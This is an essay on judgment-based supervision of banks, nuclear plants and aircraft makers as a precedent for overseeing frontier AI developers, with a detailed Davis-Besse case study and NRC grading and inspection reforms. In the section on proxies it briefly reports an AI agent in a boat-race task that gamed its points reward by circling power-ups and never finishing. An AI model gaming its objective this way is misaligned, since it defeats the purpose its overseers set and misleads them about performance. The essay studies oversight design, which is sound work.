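# Judgment-based supervision of banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers as a precedent for AI

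## What supervision adds to rules

Supervision is the continuing oversight of particular firms by officials who can demand private information and decide how to respond to it. Governments use it in a few industries, chiefly banking and nuclear power, where one firm's failure can hurt many people outside it. Daniel Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* traces American bank supervision to state governments in the early 1800s and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that has chartered and examined national banks since 1863. Judgment-based supervisors check that firms obey the law, as many inspectors do, but they also act on their own assessment of a firm's risks, even when the firm has broken no specific rule.

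### Rules, discretion and delegation

Under regulation by rule, the more familiar arrangement, a legislature or agency writes down in advance what people must or must not do, and an inspector compares their conduct with the text. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a speed limit. A driver knows before setting out that 70 miles per hour is the most the law allows, and a speed camera can settle any dispute. Some laws state only a principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", so somebody must decide case by case what was reasonable.

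Supervisors can act even when no law applies. In the nineteenth century, examiners from the Comptroller's office could demand that a national bank change imprudent practices, even if those practices did not violate the National Banking Act.

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to decide what to examine, how serious a problem is and what to require. The Comptroller could put a bank into receivership for breaching the Act, but sometimes chose not to, because closing it would have cut off credit to nearby businesses.

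A regulator delegates when it authorizes someone else, often the firm's own employees, to make official findings on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, lets some Boeing employees determine for the agency whether parts of a Boeing design meet federal safety standards. The Federal Reserve uses a milder form that stays inside government. Its Board of Governors writes the rules for the banks it oversees and, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Supervision & Regulation*, leaves the examining to regional Reserve Banks. The important difference from Boeing is that no bank employee makes the findings.

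### Why a rule needs a proxy

Rules work best when officials can measure the thing they care about. An environmental agency can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with the legal limit. Nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing this way, so, as Tarullo points out, regulators could not monitor compliance with a rule that capped it at, say, 1 percent.

So they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for safety. For banks the main proxy is capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and therefore absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The rules give each type of asset a risk weight, and the higher the weight, the more capital the bank must hold against the asset.

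A firm can satisfy a proxy like this while its risk grows. The first international capital rules, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote and US agencies adopted, gave a weight of zero to credit lines (promises to lend on demand) of up to one year, and 50 percent to longer ones. At the 8 percent minimum then in force, a bank that promised companies $1 billion for thirteen months needed $40 million of capital, but it needed none if the promise lasted 364 days. A large share of credit lines came to last just under a year. Regulators had presumably chosen the zero weight expecting a mix of durations, many of them very short, so once banks had bunched their lines near the one-year limit, the same weight covered riskier promises. No bank had broken a rule and the public could not see the change, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported it.

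After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer more formally uncommitted lines, with an informal assurance that the money will be there. Banks do not report uncommitted lines to regulators, so somebody has to be inside the bank to spot them.

The proxy can fail even when nobody games it. Risk weights for mortgages are set on the assumption that lenders check whether borrowers can pay, so a careless lender can meet the capital requirement and still hold too little capital for the loans it made. Silicon Valley Bank reported capital ratios well above the legal minimum before it collapsed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had already cut the market value of its bonds, but the rules for banks of its size let it leave those losses out of the ratio until it sold the bonds.

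Even direct measurement only partly prevents firms from gaming rules. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the cars' software recognized the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test ran. Exhaust is about as easy to measure as anything a regulator deals with, but exhaust during the test was still a proxy for exhaust on the road. AI researchers have seen the same problem in their own systems. The Institute for Law & AI recounts how researchers trained a software agent to collect points in a boat race, assuming that points went with finishing quickly. The agent scored far higher by circling through the same power-ups, crashing into other boats and never completing the course.

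### Effort follows the measure

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured tasks makes people work harder at those tasks but draws their attention away from the rest. They found that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for attention.

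Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it is sometimes best to pay no bonus at all, even for work that can be measured. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much attention he gives to detail. If the detail is essential, and every hour spent on one is taken from the other, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. They were partly thinking of the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores.

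Suppose that a safety department, in place of the builder, has 100 hours of staff time a week. It spends some of them on a standard set of tests, whose results go to the regulator, and the rest on an open-ended search for faults that no test covers, which produces no score. Suppose also that both kinds of work are necessary. A simple, invented formula for this sets safety equal to the square root of the two numbers of hours multiplied together, so that safety falls to zero if either kind of work stops.

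| Hours on scored tests | Hours on open-ended search | Safety achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If test results rise with the hours in the left column, a regulator who sees only those results will see steady improvement from the top of the table to the bottom. A bonus for good scores, or a fine for bad ones, pushes the firm down the table, toward more testing and less search. Extra hours do not easily make up for the lost safety. If the incentive shifts the split to four to one, the firm needs 125 hours (100 on tests and 25 on search) to be as safe as it was with 100.

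In the strictest version of the model, the slide reaches the bottom row, because the worker minds an hour of either task equally, so even a small reward for one task leads the worker to spend every hour on it. Real firms would usually stop sooner, since they have their own reasons to avoid disasters. The case for weak rewards is also less convincing when the tasks help each other. If running the tests teaches engineers where to search, rewarding the tests becomes more attractive, but whether it does has to be checked for each industry. The model is about pay, so applying it to regulation is an analogy, although the threat of a fine gives a firm much the same incentive as the promise of a bonus.

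Regulators should keep measuring when they add supervision. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories seldom pay by the piece, and that those that do often monitor quality carefully as well. The argument for supervision is similar, in that the regulator keeps the rule and also sends someone to examine the work it doesn't measure.

### Information and authority

Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, about the companies that train the most capable AI models, reduces supervision to two elements. The first is the power to gather information. Supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, observe meetings and question employees at every level without opening a formal investigation. The second is discretion to act on what they learn, by giving informal guidance, requiring changes, delaying a product launch or, at the extreme, revoking a license.

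The power to demand information and the power to impose consequences are of little use without each other. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that a right to ask for anything involves discretion, because someone must choose what to ask for. Without the power to impose consequences, officials could see a disaster coming and be unable to act. The essay adds that the more predictable a firm's reports are, the more easily the firm can arrange its affairs to look good in them, and that unexpected questions are the best countermeasure.

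The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* gives the usual official explanation of what these powers are for, which is that no set of rules can anticipate every possible risk and supervision seeks to fill the gap. It likens examiners to referees, but unlike referees, examiners can penalize legal conduct that looks likely to end badly. Tarullo finds the official purpose too general to be useful. Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so critics can blame almost any bank failure on supervision.

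In Tarullo's account, the decisions of individual examiners in the 1960s, when few binding rules of this kind existed, together set the national trade-off between more lending and fewer bank failures. Since the first binding capital rule in 1985, the rules have increasingly set that trade-off, and he sees the purpose of supervision today as protecting it. Supervisors look for practices that comply with the rules but leave a bank less resilient than regulators intended, and they get the bank to correct them. For example, when credit lines bunch at 364 days, supervisors can press the banks concerned to deal with the extra risk.

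This should cost less than tightening the rules for every bank in anticipation of the few that will find a way around them. But if supervisors are there to protect a trade-off that others have made, they should not quietly raise the requirements because they would have preferred a stricter one. Where no rule applies, Tarullo accepts that supervisors must make the trade-off themselves, preferably with guidance from senior officials.

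### What discretion costs

Supervision is less predictable for firms than fixed rules are. A bank may not learn that a practice is unacceptable until an examiner objects. Wills concedes that supervised firms may not always know how to comply, and that overzealous supervisors could delay useful products.

The more serious objection is that supervision can be arbitrary. Two firms that behave identically may be treated differently because two officials disagreed, or because an official disliked one firm's management. Schuett and colleagues list bias and arbitrariness among the drawbacks of regulating by broad principles, which typically give officials significant discretion. Specific rules at least formally treat all firms alike, and they are often cheaper to enforce.

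Much of the work is also secret. Bank supervisors generally keep their communications with a bank confidential, and the public usually learns about them only after a collapse, when an agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) publishes a review. Tarullo notes that this distorts the evidence, because the reviews describe failures in detail but never include banks that timely supervision saved. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether a supervisor is good or just lucky.

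Another risk is capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it regulates at the public's expense. It can come from material rewards, such as the prospect of a better-paid job at the firm, or from an outlook that officials and managers come to share after years of meetings. Discretion makes capture worse because a supervisor who chooses what to investigate can do a firm a large favor by not asking about a problem. An official who enforces a fixed rule, such as a speed limit, has little room for such favors.

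Because of these drawbacks, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind Wills's essay, reserves supervision for cases where it can achieve the objective, no other form of regulation can, and the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials so much freedom. Tarullo accepts the theoretical case for bank supervision but doubts that the current American system can achieve its objectives.

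### Three regulators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States, and its resident inspectors are permanently based at the plants. It relies on detailed regulations and guidance, though Schuett and colleagues note a shift toward broader principles. The NRC uses judgment mainly when its inspectors decide where to look and how much a fault matters.

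The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of British banks and insurers. Its business plan lists 1,254 firms, of which 686 take deposits and 568 sell insurance (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026). The PRA relies on judgment more openly than the other regulators. An early PRA statement called its approach "very clearly based on judgement rather than narrowly rules-based", and in 2023 the PRA still listed reliance on supervisors' judgment among its core principles.

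The FAA approves new aircraft designs before they enter service. American aviation also has rules for who may fly the planes and how airlines must maintain them, as the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare notes. The FAA bases its approvals on written standards, but deciding whether a complicated design meets a standard takes expert judgment, and the agency delegates much of that judgment to the manufacturer's own staff.

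These arrangements differ, so success in one is weak evidence that another will work. An NRC inspector watches a physical plant whose hazards engineers have studied for decades. A PRA supervisor assesses a business, including plans it has not yet carried out. The FAA relies on people on Boeing's payroll for much of its checking.

The proxy problem is harder still for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Nuclear engineers at least agree on a measure of risk, the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, while *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that nobody has an agreed measure of a model's safety. A supervisor would also have few rules whose purpose it could protect. State laws in California and New York imposing transparency and safety obligations on these developers took effect only in 2026, according to Koonin (2026), and the federal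 government has preferred a "light touch". What access, powers, staff, money and independence would officials need to supervise such companies, and where do the precedents from banks, reactors and aircraft stop applying?

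## Placing inspectors at the site: US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets much of its information from its resident inspectors. Each operating plant has at least two, who work from an office on site and live nearby. They see how the plant runs from day to day, including much that its owner would have no reason to report.

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974, and the NRC adopted the practice in 1977. Twenty inspectors started work at their sites in 1978, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the agency. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident sped up the program, and by 1981 the NRC had resident inspectors at every operating plant.

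### The work of a resident

Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations requires a plant's owner to give resident inspectors free office space and immediate, unfettered access to the plant, equal to that of regular employees, as long as the inspectors follow the security and radiation rules. The plant's staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Anything the owner tells the NRC must be complete and accurate.

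In a normal week, residents watch the operators in the control room, read the logs and sit in on the meetings where managers plan maintenance. They walk through the plant to check that safety equipment is ready to work and that fire protection is in order. When workers take a pump or a valve out of service, residents check whether the plant has considered what else could go wrong in the meantime. They also review the log of the plant's corrective action program, where employees record faults and what they did about them. A plant can add several hundred reports a month, so residents sample the log daily, look for trends twice a year and follow a few problems in depth.

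Written procedures set the number of checks, and resident inspectors choose which areas to check. The fire protection procedure, for example, called for 16 to 24 checks until 2026.

Resident inspectors are generalists, so the NRC also sends specialists from its regional offices to examine engineering, radiation protection, emergency plans, security and operator testing. Engineering has taken the most time. Michael King's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a paper by the NRC's top career official, describes a four-year cycle with one large team inspection of 490 hours and three narrower ones of 210 hours each, an average of 280 hours a year. The teams look for hidden design flaws in safety equipment that a resident would be unlikely to notice when walking past.

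King also provides some evidence that daily presence works. Over ten years, NRC inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure that covers how plants find and fix their own problems. Twelve of them ranked one step above the lowest grade of seriousness, and the special team that visited every two years to examine this subject made none of those twelve. Residents and individual regional inspectors were more likely to catch such problems during routine work. Twelve is a small number, though, and the count excludes any problem that everyone missed.

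### Keeping residents objective

Working beside the same managers for years exposes residents to capture, and the NRC has several rules to guard against it. The agency's instructions, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, ask inspectors to be "free from both partiality and antagonism" in their personal relationships as well as at work. Residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Their supervisors are expected to talk with them several times a week, watch each of them at work once a year and assess their objectivity in the annual performance review. Among other things, supervisors look at whether residents independently check information from the plant.

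Senior NRC managers also ask the plant's managers for feedback on the agency's work there. This could expose a hostile or incompetent inspector, but it might also encourage resident inspectors to be agreeable.

Ethics rules forbid NRC staff to own shares in companies on an agency list, which includes plant owners. Some staff have broken these rules, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) lists an investigation into employees who held prohibited securities. It also lists an investigation into inconsistent guidance on resident inspectors' postings and objectivity.

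The NRC also limits how long a resident can stay at one plant. In September 2025, the commissioners raised the limit from seven years (NRC, 2013) to ten (Safford, 2025) because the posts were hard to fill. The old limit had forced residents to move at least every seven years (Hanson, 2025). In June 2026, the NRC made the same change for residents at fuel-cycle sites, which process uranium and make reactor fuel (NRC, 2026). Residents who reach the limit can take a post at another plant, because the agency does not cap total time in the job.

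A longer posting gives an inspector more time to learn the plant, but also more time to make friends there. The commissioners asked for a later study of whether the change helps the NRC recruit and keep residents, but not for one on objectivity. The agency did have a shortage of residents. According to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026), seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their intended staffing in 2025, though this was an improvement on earlier years. The NRC also got a red rating, the worst, on its own measure of whether residents gain experience at other sites, which it blamed on that autumn's government shutdown.

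### What the residents saw at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, which holds the nuclear fuel and the hot, pressurized water that cools it. Acid had eaten through six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had bulged and started to crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. In a preliminary analysis, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years while NRC resident inspectors were stationed at the plant.

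GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in detail how they missed it. The cooling water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles passed through the lid, and three had cracked. Water that escapes from a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry, harmless crystals, but sometimes it stays liquid. An industry study had concluded that the liquid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year.

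The signs had been building up since 1998. Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose from 0.06 gallons a minute or less to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. After the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve in 1999, leakage settled at between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, well above the earlier level. The NRC did not pursue the difference because its limit was one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak responsible for the hole had been about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. Any leak from the vessel was illegal, but nobody knew that this water came from the vessel. The NRC had set the one-gallon limit in 1973 as a proxy, based on what instruments could measure at the time, and a plant could comply with it while its reactor corroded.

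Other signs were visible to anyone in the building. The coolers that chill the air around the reactor had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. FirstEnergy made this cleaning part of its routine maintenance. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but they clogged hundreds of times and contained rust. NRC inspectors reported the clogging and rust in 1999 but concluded that they were a "distraction to plant personnel".

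The clearest evidence came in 2000, when the plant stopped to refuel. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two residents a report with photographs of rust-colored acid deposits on the lid. The resident did not remember it, but told GAO that he would not have thought the deposits significant because he did not know what they might mean. The other resident said he had quite possibly read the report and assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting. FirstEnergy recorded that it had cleaned the lid, but much of the acid was still there.

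### What went no further

The resident inspectors knew about every sign of leakage. They told regional officials about conditions at the plant, but the regional office did not send more inspectors or ask for a closer look. The branch chief whose staff oversaw the lid inspection in 2000 said he had known nothing about the acid problems. The regional inspector who oversaw that inspection did not know of the NRC's own bulletins on boric acid. Staff did not routinely pass on information that seemed unimportant, so the news never reached a corrosion specialist who might have understood it.

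Davis-Besse also got less attention at the NRC's regional meetings because the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer. The regional office was busy with plants that had worse records, and its senior engineer post for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of a year from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. In 2000 a new oversight system restricted inspection reports to problems of more than minor significance. The leakage then no longer appeared in the reports, because it was below the limit.

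The NRC had known for decades that boric acid could corrode steel. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a later NRC booklet, recounts that in 1993 the agency considered whether leaking nozzles could badly damage a reactor lid. It agreed with the industry that this was unlikely, because plants would notice the leak first. The NRC had a procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid, but inspectors rarely used it, and the agency dropped it in 2000.

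More inspectors might not have been enough. GAO doubted that full staffing would have led anyone to follow up on the signs, and NRC officials said the agency would have acted only on signs it considered a significant safety concern. The resident inspectors had the access they needed, but they lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw and an easy way to raise odd observations with someone who could. Outside assessors working inside an AI company would also need relevant knowledge and an easy way to consult experts.

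### Why the plant kept running

The NRC almost forced an earlier inspection for a different reason. In spring 2001 the operator of a South Carolina plant found nozzles with cracks running around them, which could make a nozzle snap off and leave a hole in the reactor. That August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refueling stop, at the end of March 2002.

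NRC staff thought Davis-Besse was probably leaking already. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. A leak from the vessel would have been grounds for ordering a shutdown, but the agency decided it needed direct proof, which it could get only by shutting the plant down to look. So the staff drafted an order on the broader ground that the plant might be hazardous. The NRC had only once ordered a running plant to shut down, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

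The agency had no guidance for such a decision, so staff used its guidance for license changes, which contains five safety principles. In September 2001 they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one, and they later doubted that it met even that one.

The NRC staff also estimated the chance of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 per year. They multiplied the chance that a nozzle would break and cause a major leak, which they put at 1 in 50 per year, by FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such a leak would damage the core. The result was above the level that the NRC generally accepts, and GAO's consultants found that it was an underestimate. The staff had also not calculated how uncertain the estimate was, and the consultants thought the uncertainty so large that the number was of questionable value.

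In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the shutdown order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could do to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and to assign a particular operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing". Staff saw real value in the dedicated operator, but they learned after approving the deal that he would also have his regular duties.

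Managers had asked the staff whether they objected to letting the plant run until February. Some were uneasy, but none told the managers that a nozzle was likely to break off. The staff were right about this, as the cracks FirstEnergy found matched their predictions. Nobody had predicted the hole, and an inspection in December would have revealed it about seven weeks sooner.

### The reviews

An NRC task force concluded that the agency could have prevented the damage at Davis-Besse. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force found that the NRC and the industry had failed to learn from earlier cases, the owner had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not brought together what it already knew. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

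In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay in large part because of what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. Meserve, the agency's chairman, replied in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003) that one of the five findings was partly correct and the rest were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Another inspector general report, in 2003, was less damaging and largely blamed poor communication within the regional office and between the region and headquarters.

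GAO could not settle the dispute because it found nothing in the NRC's files to support or refute the charge. The agency had not documented the meeting at which it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy an explanation. Officials who use their discretion without promptly recording and explaining their decisions cannot easily defend themselves afterward, even if they were right.

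GAO also wanted the NRC to find a way to detect early when a company's safety management was declining. The NRC refused, saying this would involve it in managing the plants. GAO replied that it meant analyzing the data for warning signs, without telling owners how to run their plants.

### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

Congress and the White House have pushed the NRC to reduce the burden of inspection. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to identify improvements to its inspection programs, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise its oversight of reactors to remove unnecessary burdens (Executive Order 14300). In July 2025 the agency told inspectors to complete only the minimum number of checks in each procedure. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved a much larger revision.

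Together with cuts to security inspection, these changes reduce baseline inspection, which every plant receives however well it performs, by 38 percent. The staff's proposal gave these figures for annual hours at a typical site:

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
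| Problem-solving, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners then changed the plan (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The staff had wanted to replace the old engineering inspections with a single 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners made it every three years. That averages about 58 hours a year, down from 280. The commissioners also kept the team inspection of plants' corrective action programs, which the staff had wanted to hand to resident inspectors, but made it smaller and less frequent. The final total may therefore differ somewhat from the one in the table. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, puts it at over 1,200 hours in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*.

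The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer while inspection has hardly changed. King reports that events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half the rate of the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. Inspection hours, however, had fallen by only 7 percent, and many inspection procedures rarely produced findings. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026) that the changes "right-size our oversight program".

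Plants did improve, but they did so under about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so their record cannot show how they will perform under 1,245. King admits that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours the NRC needs. An inspection procedure that finds few problems may be a waste of time, or it may be one reason plants keep that area in order.

Every site keeps its two resident inspectors, who take over some of the specialists' work. Their own procedures take 232 fewer hours a year. Under the staff's plan, they would spend 40 to 80 hours on engineering inspections and about 60 more on emergency preparedness, security, operator training and the storage of used fuel. They would use the remaining time to cover for colleagues and help with extra inspections, since the staff expected the regional offices to have fewer people. The commissioners ordered training for residents in their new areas.

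The plan keeps the part of the system that King's figures support. But Davis-Besse had resident inspectors, just no specialist who understood what they were seeing. King acknowledges that inspectors may miss hidden faults without large teams and may be slower to spot the early causes of a decline. The plan also cuts the time for reviewing boric acid corrosion.

Inspectors will also write less down. Under the new rules, a problem generally goes into a public report only if it had an actual impact, such as disabling safety equipment. A problem that only reduces a safety margin counts as minor. Plants must still fix minor problems, but since 2005 the NRC's instructions have stressed that inspectors must not track or chart them. A single clogged filter is a minor problem, but at Davis-Besse filters clogged hundreds of times, and that repetition was the warning. Resident inspectors still review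 trends in the plant's own log, which offers some protection if the plant records its problems honestly. NRC staff acknowledged that the changes reduce the chances of detecting a subtle decline in safety culture. The NRC region that had supervised Davis-Besse did not endorse the proposal, and an unpublished internal objection concerned the new threshold.

In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects of its reforms, which extend well beyond inspection. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

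The NRC plans to review the new program by December 2028, and the commissioners have said that the agency could readjust inspections if it sees a significant decline in safety. But the agency could miss such a decline. Davis-Besse received only the best rating, green, from the start of the oversight system in April 2000 until workers found the hole.

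## Grading what inspectors find

Davis-Besse's green rating came from a grading system that the NRC had introduced in April 2000. The agency had dropped its older system because plant owners and auditors distrusted it, for different reasons. Both systems produced supervisory ratings, which are grades with set consequences. Senior officials chose the grade under the old system, but they mostly calculate it under the new one.

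### Scores from a board of managers

For about two decades the NRC graded plants through its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP. *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Taylor, 1996) describes the program's final form. Every 18 to 24 months, a board of three senior NRC managers, two from the regional office and one from headquarters, gave each plant a 1 (superior), 2 (good) or 3 (acceptable) in four areas: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. A plant with straight 1s was inspected less and waited longer for its next assessment, while a plant with a 3 was inspected more in the weak area.

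In 1995 the NRC asked for comments. Twenty-one owners, who ran about two-thirds of the country's plants, and their trade association replied. More than half of the respondents brought up the numerical scores, although the questionnaire had not asked about them. One owner wrote that the grades rested on opinion rather than consistent criteria, and a manager at another plant wanted owners to be able to predict their own scores. A few respondents defended the process as fair.

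Owners also complained about how investors used the scores. A plant with a 3 complied with every NRC regulation, but investors, state regulators and the press tended to read scores of 1, 2 and 3 as good, fair and fail, which could cost the owner money. Companies have an interest in abolishing bad grades. The commissioners had heard this complaint for more than seven years and kept the scores each time.

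In 1997 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the NRC had let safety problems persist at some plants, partly because it relied on owners' promises to fix them. GAO also criticized the Watch List, where senior NRC managers put poorly performing plants. According to *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a page by the advocacy group EFMR that quotes the audit, the consultants Arthur Andersen had found 10 plants that were not on the list but had performance data similar to plants that were. Being on the list did not reliably lead to repairs either. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent eight of SALP's last ten years on it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011).

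Lochbaum (2014) argued in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* that the areas were so broad and the periods so long that officials could easily pick a few examples to support what they already believed about a plant. NRC staff had reached a similar view by the end. In *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, Travers (1999) called the agency's oversight "frequently subjective" and conceded that outsiders could not always follow or predict what the agency did.

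### Four colors

The replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, divides safety into seven areas called cornerstones. Three concern reactor accidents: preventing the events that start them, keeping emergency systems ready, and maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material. The others are emergency planning, workers' radiation doses, radioactive releases to the public, and security.

The NRC grades two kinds of evidence in these areas. One is performance indicators, which are figures that the plant reports every quarter. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* lists 17 of them, including the number of unplanned scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year. In the second quarter of 2016, the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey had its fourth unplanned scram, and the indicator turned from green to white.

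To make a finding, an NRC inspector must show that the plant fell short in some way and that this caused a fault. A pump that breaks by bad luck does not count, because the NRC treats such failures as part of the normal risk of running a reactor. If the problem is more than minor, it becomes a finding and is graded with a color.

For a fault that could contribute to a reactor accident, the color depends mainly on how much the fault raised the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per year that would damage the core. Analysts estimate this increase using a computer model of the plant.

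If a fault would add 6 in 100,000 to a plant's normal rate over a whole year, but the plant repairs it after 30 days, it raises the year's average by 6 in 100,000 × 30/365. That is about 4.9 in a million, so the finding is white. The plant's normal rate doesn't affect this increase. For example, a normal rate of 2 in 100,000 would rise to an average of about 2.49 in 100,000, which is the same increase of 4.9 in a million.

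The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026). The last column shows how this fault's color would change with its duration.

| Color | Rise in yearly core damage frequency | Duration of the example fault |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Up to 6 days |
| White | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | 7 to 60 days |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | 61 days or more |
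| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Never |

A second scale, ten times stricter, applies to accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material early.

Staff have to use judgment when they choose the inputs. The color of the example fault depends on when it began, which a plant may not know if nobody tested the equipment for two months. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) tells staff that they do not need to prove their assumptions and will often have to use engineering judgment. The agency wants different people who start from the same assumptions to arrive at the same color. White and yellow each cover a tenfold range, which leaves some room for error. When the models cannot estimate a fault's effect well, staff can use a separate method with qualitative criteria.

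If a finding looks worse than green, a panel of NRC managers chooses a preliminary color, and the owner can contest it before the decision is final. The agency aims to finish within 255 days, which is slow for a system that updates its assessment of each plant every quarter. But the owner can at least dispute specific points, such as how long a valve was stuck or whether operators would have noticed in time. Under SALP, it had to dispute a board's general opinion of the plant.

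### From colors to consequences

The NRC then looks up its response in a table called the Action Matrix. This is a shortened version of the one in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

| Category | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green results, or white findings that the plant identified itself | Baseline inspection |
| 2. Regulatory response | Other white results | An extra inspection of causes and repairs |
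| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow | A broader extra inspection and a meeting with the head of the NRC region |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Several yellows or one red | A much larger inspection, written commitments and possibly a shutdown order |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | Unacceptable safety margin | The plant may not operate |

Officials can do more or less than the table prescribes if following it seems wrong, but they must do so openly. The regional office explains its reasons in a memo, the agency's top career official approves the exception and informs the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the memo.

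In January 2026 the commissioners made the table more lenient in two ways. Three white results in the same broad area of performance used to move a plant to the third category, but now any number of them leaves it in the second. White findings that a plant identifies on its own also no longer count against it, although inspectors still check the repairs.

Gavrilas (2025) had proposed both changes in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*. If the NRC does not count faults that a plant finds itself, the plant has a reason to look for them before it needs the equipment in an emergency. This also brings back some discretion, because NRC staff must decide who deserves credit for finding a fault, and past inspection reports did not always make this clear. Gavrilas estimated that plants had identified roughly 20 percent of white findings.

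The argument for no longer adding up whites is weaker. Gavrilas noted that no plant had reached the third category through added-up whites since 2015. That suggests the change will do little harm, but also that the old rule imposed little burden. Three unrelated failures in one area can reveal something about a plant's management that none of them would reveal alone.

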